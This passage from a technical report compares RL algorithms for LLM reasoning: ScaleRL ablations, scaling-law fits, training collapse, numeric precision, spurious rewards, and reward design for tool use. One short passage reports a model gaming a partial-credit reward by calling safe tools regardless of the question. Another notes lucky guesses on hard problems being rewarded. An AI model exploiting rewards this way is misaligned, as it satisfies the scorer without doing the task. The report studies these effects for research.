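| Dividing advantages by the whole batch's standard deviation | Algorithm | Similar results for all three options | Similar asymptote |

To decide how close two asymptotes must be to count as similar, the team ran ScaleRL three times with the same settings. The fitted asymptotes varied by at most ±0.015, so the team treats differences within 0.02 as noise. That margin may be too narrow, since it rests on only three runs, and two runs at opposite ends of the range would differ by 0.03. It was also measured on the finished recipe, which is stable, and the baseline may well vary more. Even so, the 9-point effect of precision on the baseline is far larger than the margin. The changes from removing any one component of ScaleRL are all within the margin.

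The two columns can both be right because each change helps less when the other is already in place. The baseline calculates each importance ratio by dividing the trainer's probability for a token by the sampler's. Rounding errors in either program distort the ratio, and DAPO's clip can then discard a token it should have kept. Higher precision makes the ratios more accurate, while CISPO keeps the gradient of every token, so inaccurate ratios do less damage.

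Higher precision alone raised the baseline's asymptote to 0.61, the same as that of the finished recipe with all its other improvements. The baseline seems to have had faults that held it below a ceiling that several different fixes would have let it reach.

Some of the apparent ceilings in the shorter runs may also reflect instability. The baseline began to break down at around 3,500 GPU-hours. With higher precision it lasted until about 6,000, and with CISPO until about 7,000. A curve fitted to a run that is starting to break down will level off too early, and we can't tell from the fit whether the cause is instability or a true limit on what the algorithm can learn.

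Tuning also affects the ceiling. As DAPO's upper clipping limit increased, its ceiling rose and then fell. CISPO gave about the same results with three different caps. Khatri and colleagues accept that a carefully tuned DAPO can reach CISPO's ceiling, but they prefer CISPO partly because it doesn't need the tuning.

Within a well-built recipe, then, the switch of loss function was worth a change in B from 1.77 to 2.01. With the invented numbers above, that is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2 at 8,000 GPU-hours. At 100,000 it would be 1.7, but by then both runs would be within a thousandth of the same ceiling, so the large multiplier would correspond to almost no difference in ability. (The team estimated these two slopes after fixing A at the average for all the runs, which makes B comparable but rules out any difference in the ceiling.)

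A component that seems redundant in one model may matter in another. The team also removed the precision fix while training Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 family with 17 billion active parameters, and the recipe did worse.

### Model size, answer length and batch size

The same fits show how other changes affect the ceiling. The baseline for this table is the finished ScaleRL recipe with an 8-billion-parameter model, about 14,000 tokens per answer and 768 rollouts per update.

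| Change | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 512 rollouts per update | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Switching from the smaller model to Scout raised the ceiling by 10 points, and Scout passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute that model used. Scout also had different pretraining, so the gain reflects a better base model, not size alone. Longer answers and larger batches each added 3.5 points, slightly more than the amount by which two identical runs might differ. Varying the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, with the total batch size fixed, made no clear difference.

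Both the longer answers and the larger batch make training look worse at first. Assuming a starting score of 0.30, the fitted curves predict a score of 0.53 for the model with longer answers after 16,000 GPU-hours, compared with 0.60 for the standard version. The model with longer answers would take the lead at around 35,000 GPU-hours. A team that chose its settings from short experiments would probably reject both changes. Small experiments that compare algorithms carry the same risk, since a method that learns fast can score highest in them and still have the lower ceiling.

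All of these asymptotes are for held-out problems from the training collection, which make performance easier to predict but cover a narrower range. On other tests, runs with small batches stopped improving early even while their scores on the held-out problems kept rising. A higher asymptote on the held-out problems is evidence of a better recipe, but it doesn't guarantee an equal gain on other tests.

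### Straight lines instead of S-curves

Other researchers have found that a simpler, log-linear law often fits equally well. Under this law, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, so there is no ceiling. The middle part of a sigmoid is also nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with a slope of (A − R₀)B/4 per unit of the natural logarithm. A higher ceiling and a larger B both make that line steeper, so a run that covers only the straight part isn't enough to tell which of them an algorithm has improved.

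In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of GRPO training, then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute in total. Over the first 200 steps, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the math-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on math and code began to level off as the sigmoid predicted. The predictions matched math scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

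Runs that stop early are the main difficulty for Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, who conclude that only a run long enough to level off can reliably reveal its ceiling. They pretrained small models on records of human chess games, then used GRPO to teach them chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Most of the runs never levelled off, so the team fitted a log-linear law that also takes account of pretraining:

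$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

L is the model's error in predicting held-out games after pretraining, N its number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The function f gives the expected score at that reference point, and g gives the points gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with lower pretraining error scored higher after the same amount of RL, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster. In the team's simulations, the best share of total compute to use for RL rose with the compute budget, from about 20% at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to 28% at budgets where a 680-million-parameter model was.

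Only the smallest chess model, with 20 million parameters, had runs long enough to fit a sigmoid. The sigmoid's ceiling also depended on the pretraining error. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on math at 14 stages of pretraining, showed the same general pattern as the chess models.

Both projects trained only with GRPO, so neither tests whether one RL algorithm has a higher ceiling than another. They support the idea that RL progress is predictable over a limited range, but they don't confirm ScaleRL's ablations. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) does use the sigmoid to compare algorithms, but treats fitted ceilings as a supplement to long runs rather than a replacement for them. In one check of its fits, the estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%.

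### When training collapses

A model can't get near its asymptote if training collapses first, meaning that its score falls suddenly and does not recover. Zheng and colleagues report that runs with GRPO often collapsed when the Qwen team trained very large models. Going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) didn't help, even when the team also adjusted the clipping range, allowed longer answers or changed the training questions.

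This problem led to GSPO, which trained stably in Qwen's experiments. In Meta's experiments, however, Khatri and colleagues saw several GSPO runs break down partway through, and found no error in their code that would explain it. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Scout broke down again after every restart. Qwen's clipping range was also about ten times too narrow for Meta's model. GSPO may owe some of its stability to settings that suited Qwen's models and software.

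Training can collapse for reasons other than the update rule. In the ScaleRL experiments, training with 768 rollouts per update typically became unstable once 10–15% of answers hit the length limit. The team's reproduction of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe failed this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. ScaleRL interrupts long answers with a sentence telling the model that time is up, and it kept the share of cut-off answers below 5% for most of its training. Longer limits and larger models also reduced the problem. The result of comparing two losses could therefore depend on which one produces longer answers.

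A short comparison misses the benefit of an algorithm that prevents a later collapse in training. A long comparison includes that benefit, but attributing the whole difference to the algorithm can overstate its contribution, because better numerical precision might also have kept the old algorithm from collapsing.

### Why the sampler and the trainer disagree

Much of the instability comes from the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Even with identical weights, the two programs add numbers in different orders and round them differently, and these small errors accumulate over long answers. If their log-probabilities for each token typically differ by 0.01 in random directions, the total over 10,000 tokens will typically be off by about 1, which changes the answer's probability by a factor of about 2.7.

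*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16, the number format most developers use. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits and uses many of them to cover a wide range of sizes, which leaves fewer for precision. The next number it can store above 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.001 in FP16, an older 16-bit format with a smaller range. The wide range helps in pretraining, but by the start of RL the weights have settled and precision is more useful.

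Switching to FP16 made training more stable and improved results with GRPO, GSPO and several other methods. The benefit comes from giving the algorithm more accurate probabilities, not from making the model itself better at answering. Before RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% on the 2024 AIME in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in 32-bit precision, differences well within the noise on such a small test.

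According to Qi and colleagues, raising precision only at the output layer does not prevent collapse. In Meta's experiments, the same change added 9 points and delayed the baseline's breakdown but did not prevent it. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI instead kept BF16 in both programs and made the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts for each token. BF16 worked better than the even lower precisions the company tried.

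In mixture-of-experts models, much of the mismatch between training and inference comes from the choice of experts. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, and the change then passes through every later layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch token by token in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. In an ordinary model, it was small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, it was usually small too, but very large on occasional tokens.

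The exact statistical correction is to multiply each token's gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. It removes the bias, but those few tokens then get huge weights and fill the update with noise. Most methods therefore cap the ratio or drop tokens with extreme values. Yu and colleagues show that a fixed cap treats tokens unequally, because the ratio k depends on how confident the model was:

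$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Here p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log odds. If the odds differ by a factor of two, the ratio is 1.01 for a token to which the trainer gives a probability of 99%, and 1.9 for one to which it gives 10%. A fixed cap of 1.5 would cut the correction for the 10% token, but it would not affect the 99% token until the odds differed by a factor of more than 50. The team's method lowers the cap as the trainer's probability for the token rises.

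The method had the best average of those tested on each of three mixture-of-experts models, but its performance depended heavily on one implementation detail. For very confident tokens, the cap comes so close to 1 that it starts to act on rounding errors. Without a lower limit to prevent this, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%, a larger effect than most published differences between algorithms.

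Developers can fix the same fault by changing the number format, the software or the loss. *FP8-RL* (2026) also mentions efforts to make the two programs agree bit for bit. Only a change to the loss counts as a change to the RL algorithm in the narrow sense, so the share of progress attributed to RL algorithms depends on which fix a laboratory adopts first.

### How stale can rollouts be?

Some of the disagreement between the model that generates rollouts and the model being trained is deliberate. A synchronous system generates a batch of rollouts, waits for the longest to finish, and then updates the model while the chips used for generation sit idle. To avoid this idle time, an asynchronous system generates rollouts and updates the model at the same time, but it then trains on rollouts from slightly older weights.

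ScaleRL uses a version called PipelineRL. It sends each new set of weights to the generating chips immediately, even in the middle of an answer, and makes the trainer wait if it gets eight updates ahead. The older system that Khatri and colleagues tested also overlapped generation with training, but it generated large batches and made eight updates from each. PipelineRL was much more efficient because the chips spent less time waiting. They report similar ceilings for the two systems in the main text of their paper, but write in an appendix that PipelineRL raises the ceiling. When they put the older system back into the finished recipe, the ceiling stayed within the error margin, so the evidence for better efficiency is much stronger than the evidence for a higher ceiling.

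In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) used μ-GRPO to push staleness much further. GRPO systems commonly make about four updates from each batch of rollouts. μ-GRPO made 1,024, so a run of 4,096 updates needed fresh rollouts only four times.

With ordinary clipping, progress stalled because the clip discarded more and more tokens as the model moved away from the policy that had written the answers. Widening the clipping range to between 0 and 5 restored fast early learning, but the run later collapsed. The collapse came from wrong answers in which training had made one token extremely unlikely. The model would almost never write such an answer's beginning up to and including that token, yet GRPO kept training on the rest at nearly full strength. Ignoring the tokens that came after the improbable ones prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the improbable ones did not.

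With wrong answers of this kind removed, the method matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and took about two-thirds as long on average. The change to the update rule made training clearly more efficient, mostly by letting the hardware work without interruption. The tests covered math problems and runs of a few thousand updates, so they don't show how stale rollouts would affect the ceiling of a much longer run.

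### A long run with a modified GRPO

MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI described in June 2026, shows what a laboratory needed to keep GRPO going at a much larger scale. The model has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token, and was not trained on any worked reasoning before RL. Its largest RL job used 4,864 chips, 4,096 of them only to generate rollouts.

Microsoft AI made two changes to the loss to keep training stable, both of which modify the algorithm in the narrow sense. The first automatically adjusts the upper clipping limit to control entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. If entropy falls below a target, the limit rises so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more. The second caps the importance ratio at 50 in cases where PPO's clip doesn't limit it. Those cases had sometimes caused sudden, destructive updates.

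Other changes, made outside the loss, also helped keep training stable. When generating answers, the sampler ignores the least likely tokens at each step. At first the trainer still counted those tokens, and runs could collapse within a few steps until Microsoft AI made the trainer ignore them too. Microsoft AI also discarded any rollout more than 40 updates old and slightly lowered the learning rate as answers grew longer.

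Training still collapsed occasionally. Like the Qwen team, Microsoft AI found that returning to an earlier checkpoint often failed, because the damage was already in the weights many steps before the score fell. Instead, it used SFT to train a copy of the pre-RL model on about a million reasoning traces from the successful part of the run. The new model recovered most of the lost skill without the damage, and RL could continue. Collapses became rarer as the software and the algorithm improved.

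In Microsoft AI's run, scores on math and coding tests rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of training over thousands of steps, and the finished model reached 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. This agrees with the log-linear law but isn't a clean test of it, because during the run Microsoft AI raised the limit on answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and moved to a newer base model more than once. Longer answers and a better model were among the changes that raised the ceiling in Meta's experiments, so the steady rise could be a series of curves, each levelling off higher than the last. Microsoft AI published no matching run with unmodified GRPO, so it's unclear how much of the rise depended on its two changes to the loss.

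## How much depends on the base model, the tasks and the reward?

In RL, a model attempts a set of tasks and the reward determines which of its answers are reinforced, so training can only reinforce answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. The base model, the tasks and the reward therefore limit what any RL algorithm can achieve. Several experiments keep the algorithm fixed and vary one of these three, and the effects are often much larger than the few points that usually separate algorithms.

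### Six algorithms on one base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. They compared performance on math, programming and questions about images before and after RL. Most of the models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Llama 3.1 8B. The team measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts, for k up to 1,024.

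The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but as the number of attempts (k) grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva math test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes correct answers more frequent but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at every k.

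The same team trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms in one software framework, using 2,000 competition problems and eight rollouts per problem. The table shows the results in percent. (ReMax uses the score of the model's most likely answer as its baseline.)

| Training | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
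| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |

On the held-out problems, the worst algorithm added 13.6 points to pass@1 and the best added 17.9. On MATH-500, the gains ranged from 39.0 to 41.1 points. Most of the improvement came from using RL at all rather than from the choice of algorithm. With every algorithm, pass@1 on the held-out problems was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

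A gap of a few points can still take a lot of compute to close. GRPO reached 28.3% on the held-out problems after 450 steps instead of 150, about the same as RLOO's score in the table. By that measure, switching from GRPO to RLOO helped almost as much as tripling the number of training steps. But the table gives only one value per algorithm, so luck could account for much of a three-point gap.

The table also weakens the claim that RL narrows what a model can do. All six trained models slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH-500, and three of them did on the held-out problems. But with longer training, GRPO's pass@256 on the held-out problems fell from 68.3% at step 150 to 63.9% at step 450. By then the run had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so overfitting may explain part of the fall.

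### What pass@k can show

If a base model solves every problem in a test 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. If RL then makes the model solve 80% of the problems every time and the rest never, both measures become 80%. The base model solves more problems in 256 attempts, but this only helps someone who can generate that many answers and pick out the correct one.

Guessing doesn't explain away this result, although it can produce a high pass@k. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the AIME problems that the models rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for five of six such problems with the base model, and for four of six with the RL-trained model. Programming showed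 the same overall pattern as math, and a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

A low pass@k is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 1,024 attempts will miss the solution 90% of the time. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so there is no sharp line between amplifying an ability and creating one. If RL raised the probability of a correct proof from one in a billion to one half, it would technically have amplified an ability the base model already had, but no practical amount of sampling from the base model would have found the proof.

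### Longer training, larger models and unfamiliar tasks

One reply to Yue's team is that most RL runs are too short. In 2025, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) extended training to thousands of steps. Reasoning performance kept improving, according to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), and *BroRL* (2025) credits ProRL with showing that long training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue's longest GRPO run narrowed that range, so training length alone can't explain both results.

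*BroRL* increases the number of rollouts per problem to give the model more chances to find a rare solution. When Yue's team increased rollouts from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

Another reply is that whether RL extends what a model can solve depends on the task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled GURU, a set of 92,000 problems in math, programming, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On the AIME, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at k = 64, much as Yue's team had found, but the larger one did not catch up in the range tested. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives where from a list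 of clues, RL extended what both models could solve. Such puzzles are probably much rarer in pretraining data than math problems.

The AIME result suggests that stronger base models gain more from RL. That would fit ScaleRL, where switching to a larger and differently pretrained model raised the ceiling by 10 points, and Li's grid, where model size mattered more than the loss. But Yue's team had tested a DAPO model trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base, and the base model eventually overtook it on the AIME. The two projects used different training problems, algorithms and sampling settings, any of which could explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues found that raising the sampling temperature alone improved their trained models' pass@k at large k, and they advise treating the measure with caution.

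### New skills from old ones

It is hard to tell from math tests whether RL taught a model a new skill, because nobody knows exactly what the base model saw in pretraining. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using invented functions that transform strings of letters. The model first learned each function separately, then trained with RL on problems that applied one function to the output of another. It learned to handle combinations it had never practised, including chains of more than two functions. Next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability.

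The ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. The choice of training problems was critical. Yuan and colleagues found that RL on single functions made the model excellent at those, but it still couldn't combine them. They also argue that Yue's conclusion holds only where the base model already has a decent pass@k. MATH-500 is an extreme case, since Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of its problems at k = 256, leaving less than four points to gain.

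Other experiments also suggest that results depend on the training problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised pairs of math skills separately often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed both, and they scored near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding training problems made by joining two others raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills helps less with combined tasks.

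What the model learned before RL can matter just as much. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic in an invented number system. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Through SFT, one version learned to work forwards through the operations, another learned to work backwards, and a third learned from a random mixture of both methods. All three scored about 80% on short problems. After GRPO training on longer problems, the forwards version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards version at about 50%, while the mixed version reached at least 95%.

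RL taught the third model which method suited each problem. The algorithm, the RL problems and the reward were the same in every run, so the gap of at least 35 points came from the SFT examples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw RL produce a method absent from those examples.

Whether RL gives models new abilities is still disputed as of late 2026, and *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (Liu, Qian and Chen, September 2026) describes it as a live debate. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that RL solved held-out problems in an artificial symbol-rewriting task that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Both sides agree that RL needs component skills to work with. They disagree mostly about whether a reliable new combination of those skills counts as a new ability. In practice it probably should, since much of mathematics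 and programming consists of combining known steps. The clearest positive results, though, come from small artificial tasks.

### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that RL can improve a model's math accuracy even when the reward doesn't favor correct answers. This is surprising because the reward is RL's only information about which answers are right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under several rewards and measured accuracy on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding answers at random by 21.4, and rewarding any answer that contained a formatted box, whatever was in it, by 13.8.

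The low starting score of 49.4% inflates these gains, as described earlier, but even the corrected gain of about 6 points from random rewards is too large to ignore.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo 2 7B improved only with correct rewards, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved only with rewards that carried some information about the right answer. Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to a behavior they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python while solving a problem but never runs it. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. The share of answers with code reasoning rose above 90% after training on spurious rewards.

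By a rough calculation from those figures, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would lift the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6% if accuracy with and without code stayed the same. That is only about 8 of the 21 points gained from random rewards. Much of the rest could come from answers becoming easier for the checker to read, which would also explain the low starting score.

This result is a reason for caution about most of the comparisons in this report. DAPO's ablation, Li's grid and Scale AI's tests of PPO and GRPO all used Qwen models. If random rewards can raise a model's score, then a gain over the untrained model doesn't show that an algorithm has made good use of the reward. One algorithm might beat another only because it strengthens the model's existing behaviors faster, and the ranking could then change with a model whose existing behaviors are less helpful. There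 is a hint of this in the ablation of GRPO by Carrino's team, where removing the importance ratio and clip raised scores on Chinese math tests for Qwen models and lowered them for Llama.

A useful control would be to rerun each algorithm with random rewards and subtract the resulting gain from the original one. Shao's team recommends the simpler precaution of testing RL methods on several model families.

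### Clipping, contamination or a strong model?

Random rewards carry no information, so the updates they cause should cancel out on average. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clip, and the clip's formula suggests how this could work. Random rewards move token probabilities up and down, but once a rare token has risen past 1.2 times its old probability, the clip blocks further increases and still allows decreases, so the token tends to fall back. A token that starts above 83% can never reach that limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. Common tokens can therefore drift upwards more freely than rare ones, and a model improves if its most likely choices tend to be good. If this is right, part of GRPO's measured benefit on Qwen models is a side effect of the update rule and doesn't come from learning from the reward.

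Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident, but find that confidence alone doesn't improve its answers. They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less, and report gains outside the Qwen family too.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one after 5 billion more tokens of mid-training. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, but the outcomes still differed. The difference must come partly from the starting weights, and not only from how many good answers happen to earn a reward.

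The simplest objection is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, according to a summary of the debate in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model towards recalling memorized answers instead of working them out.

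Shao's results on the AIME fit this objection. On the 2024 questions, which may have been in the pretraining data, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Contamination and clipping could both contribute, since memorized answers are also high-probability ones. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Under any of these explanations, testing on problems newer than the model and on more than one model family would make comparisons of algorithms more reliable.

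### Which problems to train on

Two projects that used the same base model and the same algorithm show how much the choice of problems matters. The GURU team and another called SimpleRL both trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, but SimpleRL used only math problems. GURU's model averaged 43.3% over 17 tests and SimpleRL's 34.0%. On zebra puzzles, the scores were 39.4% and 0.6%. SimpleRL's model was better at what it had practised, with 87.0% on MATH-500 against 77.3%. (The two runs also differed in length and other settings, so the problems may not explain the whole gap.)

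In a more controlled test, Cheng's team trained a separate model for each of the six domains, using 3,000 problems per domain. Performance in math, programming and science improved even when the model was trained on a different domain. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved much less without training in the same domain. A model trained on all six sets together did about as well in each domain as the model trained on that domain alone, or better. This suggests that RL mostly brings out existing skill in familiar subjects, and that improving in unfamiliar subjects requires training on problems from those subjects.

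The difficulty of the problems matters too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted math problems by how often small Qwen models solved them in eight attempts. Medium problems helped most, and the hardest helped least. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than using the full dataset.

Training on very hard problems can do harm, because the model's few correct answers may be lucky guesses. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with a bare number and no reasoning, and still earned the full reward. GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, which Lambert sees as a benefit on hard problems, but this also reinforces lucky guesses.

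Filtering math problems by difficulty can hurt performance outside math. Cheng and colleagues removed problems that were too easy or that a much stronger model always failed. Training on the rest raised accuracy on the AMC, another math competition, from 52.1% to 58.4%, but lowered it on HumanEval, a simple programming test, from 82.3% to 73.1%. This result doesn't contradict the finding about very hard problems, because the filter had already removed many that were hopeless or mislabelled.

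Liu, Qian and Chen found a similar pattern without RL, by fine-tuning models on their own correct answers. They kept the number of examples and updates fixed and changed only the problems. Llama 3.1 8B started at 50.3% on a logic test. Its score rose to 55.8% after training on problems it already solved at the first attempt, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of solvable problems and 62.6% for problems it failed once but solved within eight more attempts. The method barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, which had very few such problems left.

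More data doesn't always help, and its quality matters, as it did for the comparisons used in preference training. *TIER* compares three training sets for models that call software tools, using the same reward and the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 1,240 hand-written examples, the model scored 68.9% on the public tool-use test BFCL. It scored 64.7% with about 10,000 examples from another set and 63.0% with about 60,000 from a third, slightly below the 64.3% the model scored before this training. Many of the reference answers in the largest set contradicted the tools' own specifications, so training penalized correct calls. Controlled experiments like this one use far fewer than the million or so environments that Lambert attributes to current agent training, and it isn't clear whether quality matters as much at that scale.

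### Three rewards and three algorithms

*TIER* also offers the most direct comparison of a change in reward with a change in algorithm. Its tasks require up to six tool calls, which may depend on earlier results. For instance, finding the weather at a traveller's destination requires looking up the flight first. The first set of runs varied only the reward. A simple reward checked the format and the final answer, while a second scored how closely the model's calls matched a reference solution. TIER's own reward gave partial credit for valid tool names and arguments and for calls that ran without error, and put half of the total weight on the right answer. The second set of runs used TIER's reward throughout and varied only the algorithm. The table shows accuracy in percent.

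| Reward | Algorithm | All tasks | Two calls | Three calls | Six calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer only | Batch-normalized GRPO | 66.2 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Match with a reference solution | Batch-normalized GRPO | 67.5 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 0 |
| TIER | Batch-normalized GRPO | 98.6 | 97.9 | 100 | 90 |
| TIER | GRPO | 97.2 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 95.3 |
| TIER | DAPO | 93.2 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 70 |

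Changing the reward moved the overall score by 32 points, compared with 5 for changing the algorithm. The simple reward failed because the untrained model, without examples in its prompt, never solved a task with two or more calls. Nearly all of its rollouts on those tasks therefore failed, and the advantages carried almost no signal, which no update rule could easily fix. The partial credit provided a signal by scoring some failures higher than others.

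The effect of each part of the reward also depended on the others. Compared with the simple reward, adding credit for tool calls that ran lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, because the model learned to call a few safe tools regardless of the question. Adding credit for valid names and arguments raised the score by 5.1 points, and adding both raised it by 32.4.

The algorithms did differ, however. DAPO learned fastest but solved 76% of the tasks with three calls, while batch-normalized GRPO solved all of them. Judging from the percentages, there were about 75 of these tasks, too many for luck in testing to explain the gap. There were apparently only ten tasks with six calls, so DAPO's 70% and batch-normalized GRPO's 90% differ by two tasks.

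The comparison may understate the role of the algorithm in another way, since all three algorithms used the good reward. With a sparser one, a method that explores more might have had a larger lead. The base model also accounts for part of the result. With three worked examples in its prompt and no RL, it solved 79.6% of the tasks, including about half of those with six calls. After training with either of the two poorer rewards, it solved fewer.

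## How large is the algorithmic share in the leading laboratories' models?

Public estimates for leading models measure the total gain from adopting RL for reasoning. Outsiders have to infer the later contribution of better RL algorithms from the amount of compute used for RL, its effect on scores, and the judgments of people who train the models.

### What reasoning training was worth

OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known reasoning model, trained with RL to write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match it. This is a compute-equivalent gain in units of pretraining, and the calculation has four steps:

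1. Collect the training compute and test scores of models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from pretraining compute.
3. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that by the compute used to train the model without reasoning.

If the curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of compute and GPT-4o lies on it, the last two steps reduce to

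$$\log_{10}(\text{gain})=\frac{\text{logit}(p_1)-\text{logit}(p_0)}{s}$$

Here p₀ and p₁ are the scores without and with reasoning, logit(p) is the log odds ln(p/(1−p)), and s is the amount by which ten times the compute raises the log odds. As an invented example, suppose the score rises from 50% to 75% and s is 1.15. The gain is then 9. With the same scores, it would be 24 if s were 0.8 and 5.4 if s were 1.5. The result therefore depends heavily on s, the slope of a curve fitted to a handful of models.

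On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI put the gain from GPT-4o to o1 at about 9. It made similar estimates on two math tests, for other versions of o1 and for o3, and for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, centered around 10. The OpenAI reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so extra training compute explains very little of their gains.

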